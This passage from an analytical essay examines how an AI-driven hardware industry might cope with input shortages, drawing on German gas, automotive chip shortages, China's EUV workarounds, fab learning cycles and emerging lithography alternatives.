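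Most of the lost production hasn't returned. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* reports that between February 2022 and March 2026, output fell by 15.2% in these sectors and by 9.5% in industry as a whole. The rest of industry must therefore have shrunk by about 8%, although weak exports and foreign competition may explain this better than gas does. Energy-intensive sectors lost about 53,200 jobs over the same period, according to Chemical Processing's *German energy-intensive sectors face job losses amid rising costs*. In July 2026, their output was still 0.5% lower than a year earlier (Destatis, *Production in July 2026*, 2026).

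The German case is a poor guide to an industry that doubles every year, partly because Germany could import ammonia from countries that still had gas. A self-replicating industry that already used most of the world's chips would have nobody left to import from.

The second is the size of the shortfall. If gas accounts for 1% of spending and the elasticity of substitution is 0.05, losing 20% of the gas reduces output by 2.7%, losing 30% reduces it by 11%, and losing half reduces it by 36%. If the gas supply stayed constant while all other inputs grew without limit, output could rise by at most 27%. A little substitution therefore greatly reduces the damage from a moderate loss but allows little growth.

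### Cars without cheap chips

A modern car contains a thousand or more chips, mostly controllers, power switches and sensors that fabs make at older nodes. In spring 2020, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a long slump, and chip makers gave the capacity to makers of computers and phones. When car sales recovered, chip makers had no spare capacity. In September 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut that year's car production by 7.7 million vehicles, roughly a twelfth of normal world output, and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion.

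Carmakers would have paid far more for the missing chips, since paying $100 for a one-dollar chip makes sense when it is all that keeps a $30,000 car from leaving the factory. But the fabs were full, and a few months of high prices don't justify building another one. Chips at older nodes earn thin profits, so their makers rarely keep spare capacity, and buyers have little reason to stockpile parts that have always been cheap and easy to get.

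Replacing one controller with another is also difficult because the software and the circuit board's connections are designed for a particular chip. The supplier has to redesign the board, rewrite the software and test the unit again, which takes longest for safety systems such as brakes. Carmakers often don't know which chips are in the units they buy. According to Autofile, they may know their direct suppliers' stocks well but find it harder to see further down the chain.

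Some companies got by with fewer chips. General Motors left heated seats out of some vehicles, and Peugeot fitted one of its models with needle speedometers instead of digital ones. Others built cars without the missing parts and parked them until the chips arrived.

Tesla switched to controllers it could still get and rewrote their software, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, said took weeks. By mid-2021 its engineers were developing 19 new versions of its control units. Tesla delivered 936,000 cars that year, 87% more than in 2020. Much of this growth came from its new factory in Shanghai, but that factory could not have run without chips either. Tesla could move quickly because it designs many of its own control units and writes their software, whereas most carmakers buy finished units from suppliers.

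The second shortage began with a political dispute. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips that control things like power windows and windscreen wipers. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of the company under emergency powers, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants (TTNews). Nexperia then stopped sending silicon wafers to its packaging plant in China (Tom's Hardware, *Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments*). Its European and Chinese operations needed each other to make finished chips.

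Nexperia has only about 5% of the market by revenue for the simplest kinds of silicon car chip, which consist of a single component, such as a transistor. Its share by number of chips is much higher, according to S&P Global (2025). *Chip shortage puts German carmakers in a tight spot* (Wetzel, 2025) puts its share of the global market at 40%, which probably also refers to the number of chips. Cost shares would have badly understated the risk here, as in the earlier example where chips made up 5% of costs.

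Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to approve each replacement. Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia fallout threatens automobile production* warned that production could stop before they finished approving them. An association of parts makers expected serious effects within two to four weeks, according to CarPro's *Do We Have Another Chip Shortage Coming?* (2025).

Honda was among the first to stop production, closing its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October. It also halved output at its Ontario plant, which it planned to halt completely on 30 October and restart at half capacity a week later, according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025).

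On 7 November, a Honda executive said that shipments from China had resumed and that Celaya should restart in the week of 21 November, according to a news report on LexisNexis (2025). The plant made more than 190,000 cars the previous year (Saha's *Honda halts Mexico car production* (2025)), so a 24-day stoppage would have reduced output by about 12,000. Chips were still short in December, when Honda announced that two plants in Japan would close for two days in January and then run at reduced capacity (SemiMedia's *Chip shortage forces Honda to halt and cut output* (2025)).

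The episode shows how quickly carmakers' lines can stop when a chip has no approved replacement. China let exports resume within weeks, so it doesn't show how long carmakers would have needed to replace Nexperia. Stocks at distributors gave some carmakers time to look for other suppliers, though S&P Global notes that nobody had built up those stocks as a strategic reserve.

The car shortages are the closest parallel to a robot industry that runs short of controllers. Tesla's experience suggests that a company can redesign a model around different controllers in weeks if it controls both the circuit boards and the software.

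### China without EUV machines

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. The Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. In 2022 the United States imposed much broader controls, and China has since also lost access to some advanced DUV machines. The aim was to keep Chinese chip makers at least a generation behind.

They have partly got around the restrictions by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines, a method called multiple patterning. The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure has lines of width

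w = k₁·λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture of the optics, and k₁ is a number that depends on the rest of the process and can't fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises their numerical aperture to 1.35. At k₁ = 0.3, they can print lines of 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines of 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres. The ratio is about 3.5, so matching EUV's finest layers takes up to four DUV patterns, each slotted between the lines of the others.

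TSMC made the A100 without EUV machines, using several DUV exposures for a single layer. In 2023 the Chinese phone maker Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made the same way by SMIC, China's largest chip maker. The method gets harder with each newer node. If a chip has 20 layers that would otherwise be printed with EUV, and DUV machines print each of them in three exposures, the wafer needs 60 exposures instead of 20. A DUV machine that prints about 300 wafers an hour would spend 12 minutes on each wafer, compared with about five for an EUV machine.

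The extra processing and spoiled chips are a bigger problem than the extra printing time. The fab has to coat the wafer again before each exposure and usually has to etch it afterwards. Each pattern must also line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. If each of the 40 additional passes spoiled 0.5% of the chips, the yield would fall by 18%, and at 2% it would fall by more than half.

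There are few public figures on the size of the penalty. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for products at its most advanced nodes, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If that price was per wafer, a working chip from SMIC would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. China could afford this for phones and for the AI chips it considered most important. A robot industry that had to buy its accelerators at such prices would still grow, but more slowly.

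The workaround also depends on foreign DUV machines. China still accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. In July, Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun making its own machines of the type that uses water. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML can make about 130 a year. The Chinese machines need more testing, and her source said they were still far from matching ASML's. JPMorgan analysts pointed out that a handful of machines is little evidence of how well they would work over thousands of wafers.

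China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the nearest thing to a test of how long a capable, well-funded actor that knows the technology works would take to rebuild this supply chain. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team in Shenzhen finished in early 2025, six years into the government's push for self-sufficiency in chips. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, many times the space of an ASML machine. It generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In July 2026, Potkin described the machine as still years from production.

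The project has had advantages a newcomer would normally lack. Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without them. The team takes parts from old ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film every desk. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers.

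The optics are the main reason that China's prototype lithography machine lags behind ASML's machines, because the team can't buy mirrors from Zeiss. A Chinese optics institute got the light into the prototype's optical system, but the system still needs a lot of refinement. The project could buy or salvage many of the other parts. The prototype therefore still relies on ASML's suppliers for "vitamins", the parts that a self-replicating system can't make for itself, so even a working machine would not prove that China could make the next 50.

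ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, in 2001, to the first commercially available chips made with its EUV machines, in 2019. If China meets its target, it will have gone from a prototype to working chips in three to five years. The intervals end at different milestones, because a prototype can make a few working chips long before production is reliable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that knowing which design works, and having people who helped develop it, saves many years.

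Counting from 2019, China's whole effort would take 9 to 11 years to produce its first chips. A self-replicating industry that could work with ASML and Zeiss would probably take less time, because it would have their drawings, machines and staff, and would be expanding a supply chain that already worked, as ASML is doing now. The Chinese case is more relevant to a country that has to build its own supply chain, or to an industry whose suppliers refuse to sell to it.

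It may also be too optimistic, since the target dates come from anonymous sources and the project could miss them. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, though he has a commercial interest in that view.

### Why some adapted in months and others in years

| Missing input | Uses that buyers could cut | Alternatives they already had | What a new source required | Time |
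|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian gas | Heating, ammonia and other gas-hungry products | Norwegian gas, LNG, imported chemicals | More ships and a few terminals | One winter |
| Car controllers, 2021 | Heated seats, digital displays | Other controllers, with new software and tests | Space in existing fabs | Weeks for Tesla; the industry's shortage lasted until 2023 |
| Nexperia's chips, 2025 | Very few | Similar chips from rivals, after approval | Capacity at other chip makers | Up to about four weeks of stoppages, with some shortages into January |
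| EUV machines in China | Less important advanced chips | Repeated DUV exposures | Light source, mirrors and the tools to make them | 9 to 11 years to the first chips, if the targets hold |

Gas has many uses, and some are worth much more than others. When the price rose, the users who could give it up most easily did so first. Households turned down the heating, and BASF made ammonia elsewhere, while machinery makers went on working. A chip that drives a window motor in one car model is harder to move to a higher-value use, because other models use different chips. Bearings in wartime Germany were more like gas, because they could be moved between uses more easily.

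Existing alternatives matter most in the first year after an input is lost. Gas from Norway works the same as gas from Russia, so Germany didn't have to invent a new fuel. Other controllers were also available in 2021, but each product needed engineering work before it could use them. Chinese chip makers already had DUV machines when they lost the chance to buy EUV ones, so they could carry on, though with extra steps and lower yields.

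China has had the longest delay, and it also has the longest chain of tools to develop. LNG terminals need pipes, pumps and ships that many companies make, and Germany opened its first terminal within ten months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. China has to develop both the EUV mirrors and the instruments that measure them. With more money, a project can work on several links of such a chain at once, but it can't finish testing the mirrors until the instruments work.

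Substitution gets easier with time, but in a growing industry the shortage also gets worse. If robot production doubles every year while chip output grows by 30%, designers have to cut the number of chips per robot by 35% every year. German industry cut its gas use by 26% once, in an emergency, partly by giving up production that has not come back.

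## How much physical trial and error could a more capable AI save?

A chip maker with a new process spends one to two years running test wafers, looking for faults, adjusting the process and running more wafers. An AI that chose better experiments would need fewer rounds. A fab arranged for speed could finish each round sooner, but a wafer needs several weeks to pass through a fab even if it never waits between steps. In a simulation, algorithms working with an engineer halved the cost of tuning a single manufacturing step. There is little public evidence yet of a similar saving across a whole process.

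### Why engineers can't calculate the answer

Nearly half the steps in making a chip use a plasma, for example to etch away material that the printed pattern leaves exposed. To develop such a step, engineers choose settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and wafer temperature. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that these settings allow many trillions of combinations, of which engineers usually try only about a hundred. Each trial costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy.

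The Samsung engineer, who works on yield, gives several reasons besides the interactions between steps why simulation can't replace these trials. A defect can come from contamination, a drifting machine, a variation in the materials or a mixture of these, and the fab's sensors may miss the signal that would identify the cause. As far as the engineer knows, current physics can't fully simulate the behaviour that quantum effects add at 3 nanometres. Simulations also can't include types of defect that nobody has seen yet.

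Some faults appear only in large numbers. Chip makers often test a new process on SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, which has six transistors in each cell. An array of 256 megabits therefore has 1.6 billion transistors. If a single fault ruins an array and faults strike at random, half the arrays will work only if no more than about one transistor in 2.3 billion fails. An engineer could test a million separate transistors, find no failures and still know almost nothing about whether the array will work. (Real arrays have spare cells, so they can tolerate somewhat more.)

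Reliability tests are slow for a different reason. A chip should last for years, so engineers heat it to make it age faster. By a standard formula, running a chip at 125°C (398 kelvin) instead of 55°C (328 kelvin) speeds up ageing by a factor of

exp[(E/k) × (1/328 − 1/398)] ≈ 78,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy barrier of the ageing process, here 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then represents about nine years of use. More heat would shorten the test, but it could also cause failures that never happen in normal use.

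### How many rounds fit into a year

Binder gives a wafer cycle time of 90 days for advanced nodes and assumes AI could cut it to 30. If engineers wait for each wafer to leave the fab before they start the next, that would allow twelve rounds of trial and error a year instead of four.

Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for machines, according to EmbeddedRelated. On the SemiWiki forum, jms_embedded collected published figures of one to two days per printed layer, of which only about 5 to 16 hours is processing. The whole cycle therefore takes three to five times as long as the processing. At that ratio, a 90-day cycle includes 18 to 30 days of processing, so Binder's 30 days would leave little or no time for waiting.

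Shorter waits reduce output. In the simplest model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random and take random times to process, the average time at a machine, including the wait, is 1/(1 − u) times the processing time, where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. Cutting this factor from five to two would mean keeping machines busy 50% of the time instead of 80%, so the fab would lose more than a third of its output. Better scheduling, which an AI could provide, would reduce the loss because wafers that arrive at regular intervals wait less.

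A fab can also move a few test lots, groups of up to 25 wafers that travel together, to the front of the queue. These lots finish much sooner and delay the others only slightly, but this stops working once many lots have priority.

Some machines in an ordinary chip fab treat many wafers together, so wafers wait for a batch to fill. Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to make 2-nanometre chips, processes wafers one at a time at every step. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company claims this cuts the cycle time from a typical 120 days to 50, and that it promises 15 days for urgent lots. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a set of slides by a Rapidus executive (Ishimaru, 2024), cites a simulation from 2000 in which single-wafer processing and smaller lots cut the cycle time by up to 60%. But Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker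 Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some machines handle fewer wafers this way, which raises costs and might lengthen the cycle time.

| Cycle time | Full rounds in sequence per year | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 180 days | 2 | Ishimaru, for advanced logic chips |
| 120 days | 3 | Rapidus, as typical at 2 nm |
| 90 days | 4 | Binder, for advanced nodes |
| 50 days | 7 | Rapidus's claim for its own fab |
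| 30 days | 12 | Binder's assumption for fabs with advanced AI |
| 15 days | 24 | Rapidus's promise for urgent lots |

Many questions don't need a full run. Rapidus had measurements from its first transistors 12 days after the first lot entered the fab, according to Converge Digest (2025). A transistor test needs only the lower layers of a chip, without most of the wiring above them. At one or two days a layer, a test of five layers takes five to ten days. But it can't show whether a change at an early step causes a defect hundreds of steps later, the kind of fault the Samsung engineer describes.

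Engineers can also try many variants at once. Suppose they want to find the point at which a setting becomes too strong, to within a thousandth of its range, and each wafer tests one value and shows without error whether it is too high or too low. With one wafer per round, each result halves the remaining range, so the search takes ten rounds. With nine wafers per round it takes three, and with 999 it takes one. At 90 days a round, the search takes two and a half years with 10 wafers in total, nine months with 27, or three months with 999.

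Running tests in parallel on more wafers saves time and works well for tuning one setting. But six interacting settings with ten values each have a million combinations, so somebody has to choose which ones to run. Parallel tests also do little to reveal a fault hidden by another, such as a slow transistor on a chip that doesn't work at all because its wiring is broken.

### Learning at TSMC and Rapidus

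TSMC's 2-nanometre process gives an idea of how long this learning takes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026), more than 50% of TSMC's 256-megabit test arrays worked in April 2023, more than 80% in April 2024 and more than 90% in May 2025, about half a year before mass production.

If faults strike at random, the share of arrays that work is e^(−F), where F is the average number of faults per array. F was therefore about 0.69 at the first date, 0.22 at the second and 0.11 at the third, so it halved roughly every nine months. At 120 days a round, about six rounds would fit one after another into those 25 months, although TSMC would have had many lots in the fab at the same time. If the work took six rounds in sequence, cutting each round to 30 days would have shortened it to about six months, while halving the number of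 120-day rounds would have shortened it to about a year.

Rapidus shows that quick rounds aren't enough. Its first transistors worked in July 2025, and it aimed to make working SRAM cells by the summer of 2026. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that it still had no working cells. At its claimed speed of 50 days a round, Rapidus could have completed almost ten rounds in those 16 months. The company says it will still start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. UDN's *Rapidus出師不利？* cites a Nikkei report that the high-performance version for AI will follow in April 2028 at the earliest.

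Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed sources, and it leaves unclear whether single cells fail or only larger arrays. Rapidus also has a problem with dust in its cleanroom, which an established fab solved long ago. It is a newcomer using IBM's process, and it sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn that process alongside IBM's staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. In April 2026, Rapidus (2026) announced a centre next to the fab for examining wafers and testing reliability, since getting a wafer sooner doesn't help engineers until someone has analysed it. The two companies seem to differ more in how well they know what to change than in how soon they get the next wafer. An AI might narrow that gap if it had the records and measurements that experienced engineers learn from.

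### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and her co-authors at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, built a game to compare people with algorithms. Each player had to find settings, called a "recipe", for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A simulator that the company had calibrated with real data returned measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes submitted together cost another $1,000. The player who reached the target at the lowest cost won.

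Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. They began with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Each of the three algorithms made 100 attempts, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. The researchers let one attempt continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

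The algorithms did much better when the engineer started the job and handed over partway. The best combination had a median cost of $52,000. An algorithm that took over too early had too little guidance, but waiting too long wasted money, because human intuition helped little with the fine adjustments, when several measurements have to hit their targets at once.

Halving the cost did not necessarily save time. The engineers submitted an average of four recipes per batch, so a batch cost $5,000 and the winner's $105,000 would have paid for about 21 batches. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each. If the engineer had spent $20,000 of the $52,000 before the handover, the engineer would have used 4 batches and the algorithm 16, for a total of 20. An algorithm that proposed several good recipes at once could also save time, but the study did not test that.

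The game also left out much of what makes high yield hard to achieve. It covered only one process step, and the researchers chose a simulator partly to avoid the variation between real wafers and machines. But the algorithms couldn't use the pictures and had no information about the physics, so an AI with a senior engineer's knowledge should do better.

More recent work tries to get by with less data, though each project deals with one kind of step:

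- In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026), researchers fit a simulator of deep silicon etching to a few microscope images of real cross-sections. Such images are costly, and models that learn from data alone need many more of them. The same paper describes work by Breidung and colleagues, who used sensor readings from a high-volume polishing line to predict how much material each wafer lost. That saves measurements, but not wafers.
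- *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) presents a method for producing etching recipes from a few trials, which its developers tested with a simulator.
- *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) applies the kind of algorithm from the etching game to the lasers that cut a wafer into chips.
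- *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a review from July 2026, proposes that AI should adjust the light-sensitive coating and the process together instead of one after the other. This is a plan for research and not yet a result.

### Fewer rounds or shorter rounds

The Samsung engineer expects AI to speed up the work between runs but not the runs themselves. Suppose a round takes 90 days in the fab and 30 days of analysis and planning. An AI that did the analysis and planning ten times faster would shorten the round from 120 days to 93, so the fab could fit in 29% more rounds a year. Kanarik and colleagues also expect the shortage of data to last, because near the target the settings interact in complicated ways that earlier data don't reveal.

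The opposing view is that better judgement reduces the number of rounds, and the etching game offers some support for it. A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of reaching the target, so blind search would take some 33,000 trials on average, whereas the best engineer needed about 84. (The 0.003% is a rough estimate, based on about one success in 35,000 samples.) Knowledge had therefore reduced the number of experiments about 400-fold. But the gap between junior and senior engineers was only a factor of two, and nobody knows how much further an AI that knew more than any engineer could reduce the number.

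The physical minimum is much shorter than the time chip makers take now. An AI that chose the right recipe at the first attempt would still need one full run, which takes 18 to 30 days if wafers never wait, and a six-week reliability test, for a total of about two months. TSMC took 25 months to go from half its arrays working to more than nine-tenths. Defects that show up only in volume production would add to the minimum, but a roughly tenfold speed-up is still physically possible. The two views differ over how much of that speed-up a more capable AI could achieve.

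Davidson and colleagues are closer to the optimistic view but allow for delays. They expect AI to speed up progress first in software, then in chip technology (the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML), and last in chip production, which has to wait for new fabs. Each improvement in chip technology takes months to introduce into existing fabs, and building up a large stock of the improved chips takes many more months. They think these delays would shrink as AI improved, especially after a rapid advance in software.

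A commenter on the paper by Davidson and colleagues objected that improvements at ASML would probably take longer than months, because they often require new fabs. The reply on behalf of Davidson and colleagues was "Agreed!" According to the paper's appendix, a fab can often print a new chip design straight away, but a better EUV machine has to be built and installed first. Some improvements avoid this delay, since ASML can upgrade machines already in use. The objection therefore applies most to new generations of equipment. A process may need these once it has got everything it can from the old ones.

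The forecast by Davidson and colleagues also depends on how much past progress came from thinking and how much from experiments. They estimate that each doubling of all hardware research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Progress accelerates if doubling AI's thinking alone produces more than one. If thinking and experiments can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and thinking accounts for half the effect, doubling it gives 2.5 doublings, enough for progress to accelerate. Under the same assumption, progress stops accelerating when thinking accounts for less than a fifth. If the two are needed in fixed proportions, extra thinking without extra wafers would produce nothing. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 65%, but they don't directly estimate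 the shares due to thinking and experiments.

Experiments in a real fab could measure the returns to intelligence. One team could develop a process with a leading AI system choosing the experiments while another worked in the usual way, with the same machines, cycle time and number of wafers. If the AI's team reached 90% working arrays in two or three full rounds and the other needed six, that would be strong evidence that the returns are high. If both teams needed about six rounds, the time each round takes would matter most, and chip makers would gain more from shortening it. A model that predicted a new process's yield before the wafers came out would also be strong evidence for high returns, and the Samsung engineer lists this among the results that would change their mind.

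## Could an AI make computing hardware without today's fabs and lithography machines?

By late 2026, nobody had made advanced chips in volume without ASML's machines. An AI could still get a lot of computing from older kinds of fabs, and the simplest controllers hardly need a fab. New printing methods might reduce the industry's dependence on ASML around the end of the decade, if their developers' claims are correct. Molecular manufacturing could in principle replace fabs, but the only molecular machines that copy themselves today are living cells.

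### Stamping the pattern

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine presses a patterned template into a soft coating on the wafer, hardens the coating and lifts the template off. The machine needs neither EUV light nor Zeiss's mirrors. The Japanese company Canon released the first commercial machine of this kind for chip making in October 2023. It shipped one to a research consortium, the Texas Institute for Electronics, in September 2024 (Canon, 2024).

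Canon says its nanoimprint machines can make chips at 5 nanometres and below and use up to 90% less power than EUV machines. Dai Nippon Printing says it has a template fine enough for 1.4-nanometre chips and plans to mass-produce it in 2027. But no chip maker has committed to using nanoimprint for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps*.

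The research firm SemiAnalysis is sceptical of nanoimprint lithography. Van Gerven's *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* (2025) reports its findings that templates wear out after about 50 wafers, less than a tenth of the life their makers claim, and that the error in lining up one layer with the next is about four times too large. Canon itself specifies an error of up to 4 nanometres, while *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii et al., 2024) puts the limit for critical layers of a 14-nanometre memory chip at 2.1 to 2.8 nanometres. Nanoimprint is also slower, with one imprint unit handling about 25 wafers an hour and ASML's current EUV machine 230.

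Short template life would create a new bottleneck. A fab that processed 100,000 wafers a month and stamped 20 layers on each would use up

100,000 × 20 / 50 = 40,000 templates a month.

Template makers write the original patterns with electron beams, which is slow, and someone has to inspect each copy for defects.

Nanoimprint could still take over layers that tolerate larger errors. If it replaced EUV for 5 of a chip's 20 EUV layers, each EUV machine could process a third more wafers, a slightly larger increase than ASML plans for its output in 2027. Nanoimprint may be used sooner for simpler products. Uko (2026), in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*, reports a company's claim to have used it to make chips that guide light at a tenth of the usual cost.

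### Writing with electrons

An electron beam can draw a circuit directly on the wafer, without a mask or a template. It can draw lines finer than EUV can print, but a single beam takes one to two weeks to cover a wafer, according to TechRadar's *Russian startup claims it could produce silicon wafers in five minutes*. The coating needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, and a narrow beam delivers charge slowly. Take a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a pattern that covers half of a 300 mm wafer (about 350 square centimetres) and a beam of 10 nanoamperes:

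time = 30 × 10⁻⁶ × 350 / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days.

A stronger electron beam would write faster, but the pattern would be blurrier because electrons repel one another. A machine with many beams avoids this problem, but it would need about 67,000 of them to match the 16 seconds that an EUV machine spends on a wafer. On a grid of 5 nanometres, a wafer has nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ points, so the machine would also have to process data on whether to expose each of about 180 trillion points a second. A mask avoids this because the light carries the whole pattern at once.

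Developers have tried to build such machines for decades. *Electron beam throughput from raster to imaging* (Zywno, 2016) describes the American REBL project, which aimed to expose about one wafer an hour. The Dutch company Mapper developed a machine with thousands of beams but went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. The Russian developers claim that their machine would expose a wafer in five to seven minutes, but so far they have built only the electron source, and they expect a prototype to take about three years.

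Electron beams are useful for research and speciality devices, but chip makers don't use them for mainstream production, as Lapedus explains in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*. An AI could use them to make its first chips. A hundred single-beam machines could print 20 fine layers on one wafer in about two and a half days. At 42 working chips a wafer, they would make about 6,400 chips a year, enough to test a design but not to supply an industry.

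Makers of lasers for data centres have already moved away from electron beams. The Swiss company Eulitha sells them an optical printing machine that does the work of many electron-beam tools. Compound Semiconductor's *Eulitha ramps tool deliveries for InP lasers* reports that Eulitha has enough orders to fill its factory until the middle of 2028, even though it is doubling capacity.

### Particle accelerators as light sources

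The American startup xLight wants to replace the tin droplets in ASML's machines with a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swerve from side to side and give off intense light, whose wavelength depends on the electrons' energy and the spacing of the magnets. xLight (2026) says one laser outside the fab could supply up to 16 EUV machines. The installation would measure about 100 by 50 metres (Jacobs, *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*).

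Pat Gelsinger, xLight's chairman and a former head of Intel, expects the company's laser to let each machine process 30 to 40% more wafers. On that estimate, a laser serving 16 machines would add as much capacity as five or six new ones. Sixteen such lasers would add about as much as all 85 machines that ASML plans to make in 2027.

The gain may be smaller. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, expect a more powerful source to run into other limits, such as the speed of the wafer stage and the heating of the mirrors. ASML is also improving its own source. It demonstrated 1,000 watts in the laboratory in early 2026 and aims for 330 wafers an hour by 2030, about 43% more than its current model, according to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*.

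Nobody has yet connected a free-electron laser to a production EUV machine. In June 2026 the US government finalised $150 million for xLight's prototype laser in Albany, New York (NIST, 2026), and xLight was in talks to raise another $350 million (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). The company hopes to start tests with an ASML machine in 2028. Independent work on smaller lasers is further behind. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Take a Major Step Toward Smaller, Cheaper Free-Electron Lasers* describes a compact laser that European researchers ran stably at 272 nanometres, about 20 times the EUV wavelength.

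Even if xLight succeeds, chip makers will still need ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors. By 陳's figures, the light source makes up only about 15% of the cost of an EUV machine's materials.

Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, is trying to replace the whole EUV lithography machine. It uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and can print finer lines in one exposure. The company says it has printed features 12 nanometres wide. According to TrendForce (2025), it plans to build its own fabs and begin large-scale production by 2028, and its founder says it could cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from about $100,000 to $10,000 by the end of the decade.

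Outsiders can check very little of this because Substrate has released few technical details, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis examined its published images and found them promising. Substrate says it can line up layers to within 1.6 nanometres, but they think the most advanced chips need 1.0 to 1.2. They estimate that the machine could cut wafer costs by 25% on favourable assumptions, about half the saving Substrate claims for its first wafers. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, although the firm says the analysts had no access to confidential information.

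The short wavelength of X-rays also makes printing errors more likely. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts and an X-ray photon at 2 nanometres carries 620, so the same dose of energy contains about a seventh as many X-ray photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a square 12 nanometres wide receives about 2,900 EUV photons or 435 X-ray photons. Photons arrive at random, so if a square receives N photons on average, the number varies by about one part in √N, which is 1.8% for EUV and 4.8% for X-rays. Larger variations mean more missing or merged features. X-rays can also damage transistors in the layers below.

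莊, in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, writes that the X-ray lithography startup Substrate would have to develop its own light-sensitive coatings, masks and optics, and cites experts who estimate that it needs at least five more years. Howells (2026), in *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing*, thinks it could take a decade or more. Patel and colleagues' best case is about four years from October 2025, with two years to develop the process, one for customers to design chips and one to raise output.

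### Older and smaller fabs

Fabs can make accelerators without EUV at nodes much older than the A100's 7 nanometres. Google's first TPU, a 2015 chip for running AI models, used 28-nanometre technology and DUV lithography. The table compares it with Nvidia's H100, counting 8-bit calculations and excluding any speedup from skipping zeros.

| | First TPU (28 nm, DUV) | H100 (4 nm class, EUV) |
|---|---|---|
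| Calculations a second | 92 trillion | about 2,000 trillion |
| Maximum power | 75 watts | 700 watts |
| Chip area | up to 331 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Calculations per watt each second | 1.2 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Calculations per mm² each second | 0.28 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Memory speed | 34 gigabytes a second | about 3,350 gigabytes a second |

The older chip needs about nine times as much silicon as the H100 for the same number of calculations, but only about 2.3 times as much electricity. These ratios understate the H100's advantage, because it can also do the more exact arithmetic that training requires, and its power figure includes much faster memory, which large language models need. The older chip might still be good enough for a robot-control model.

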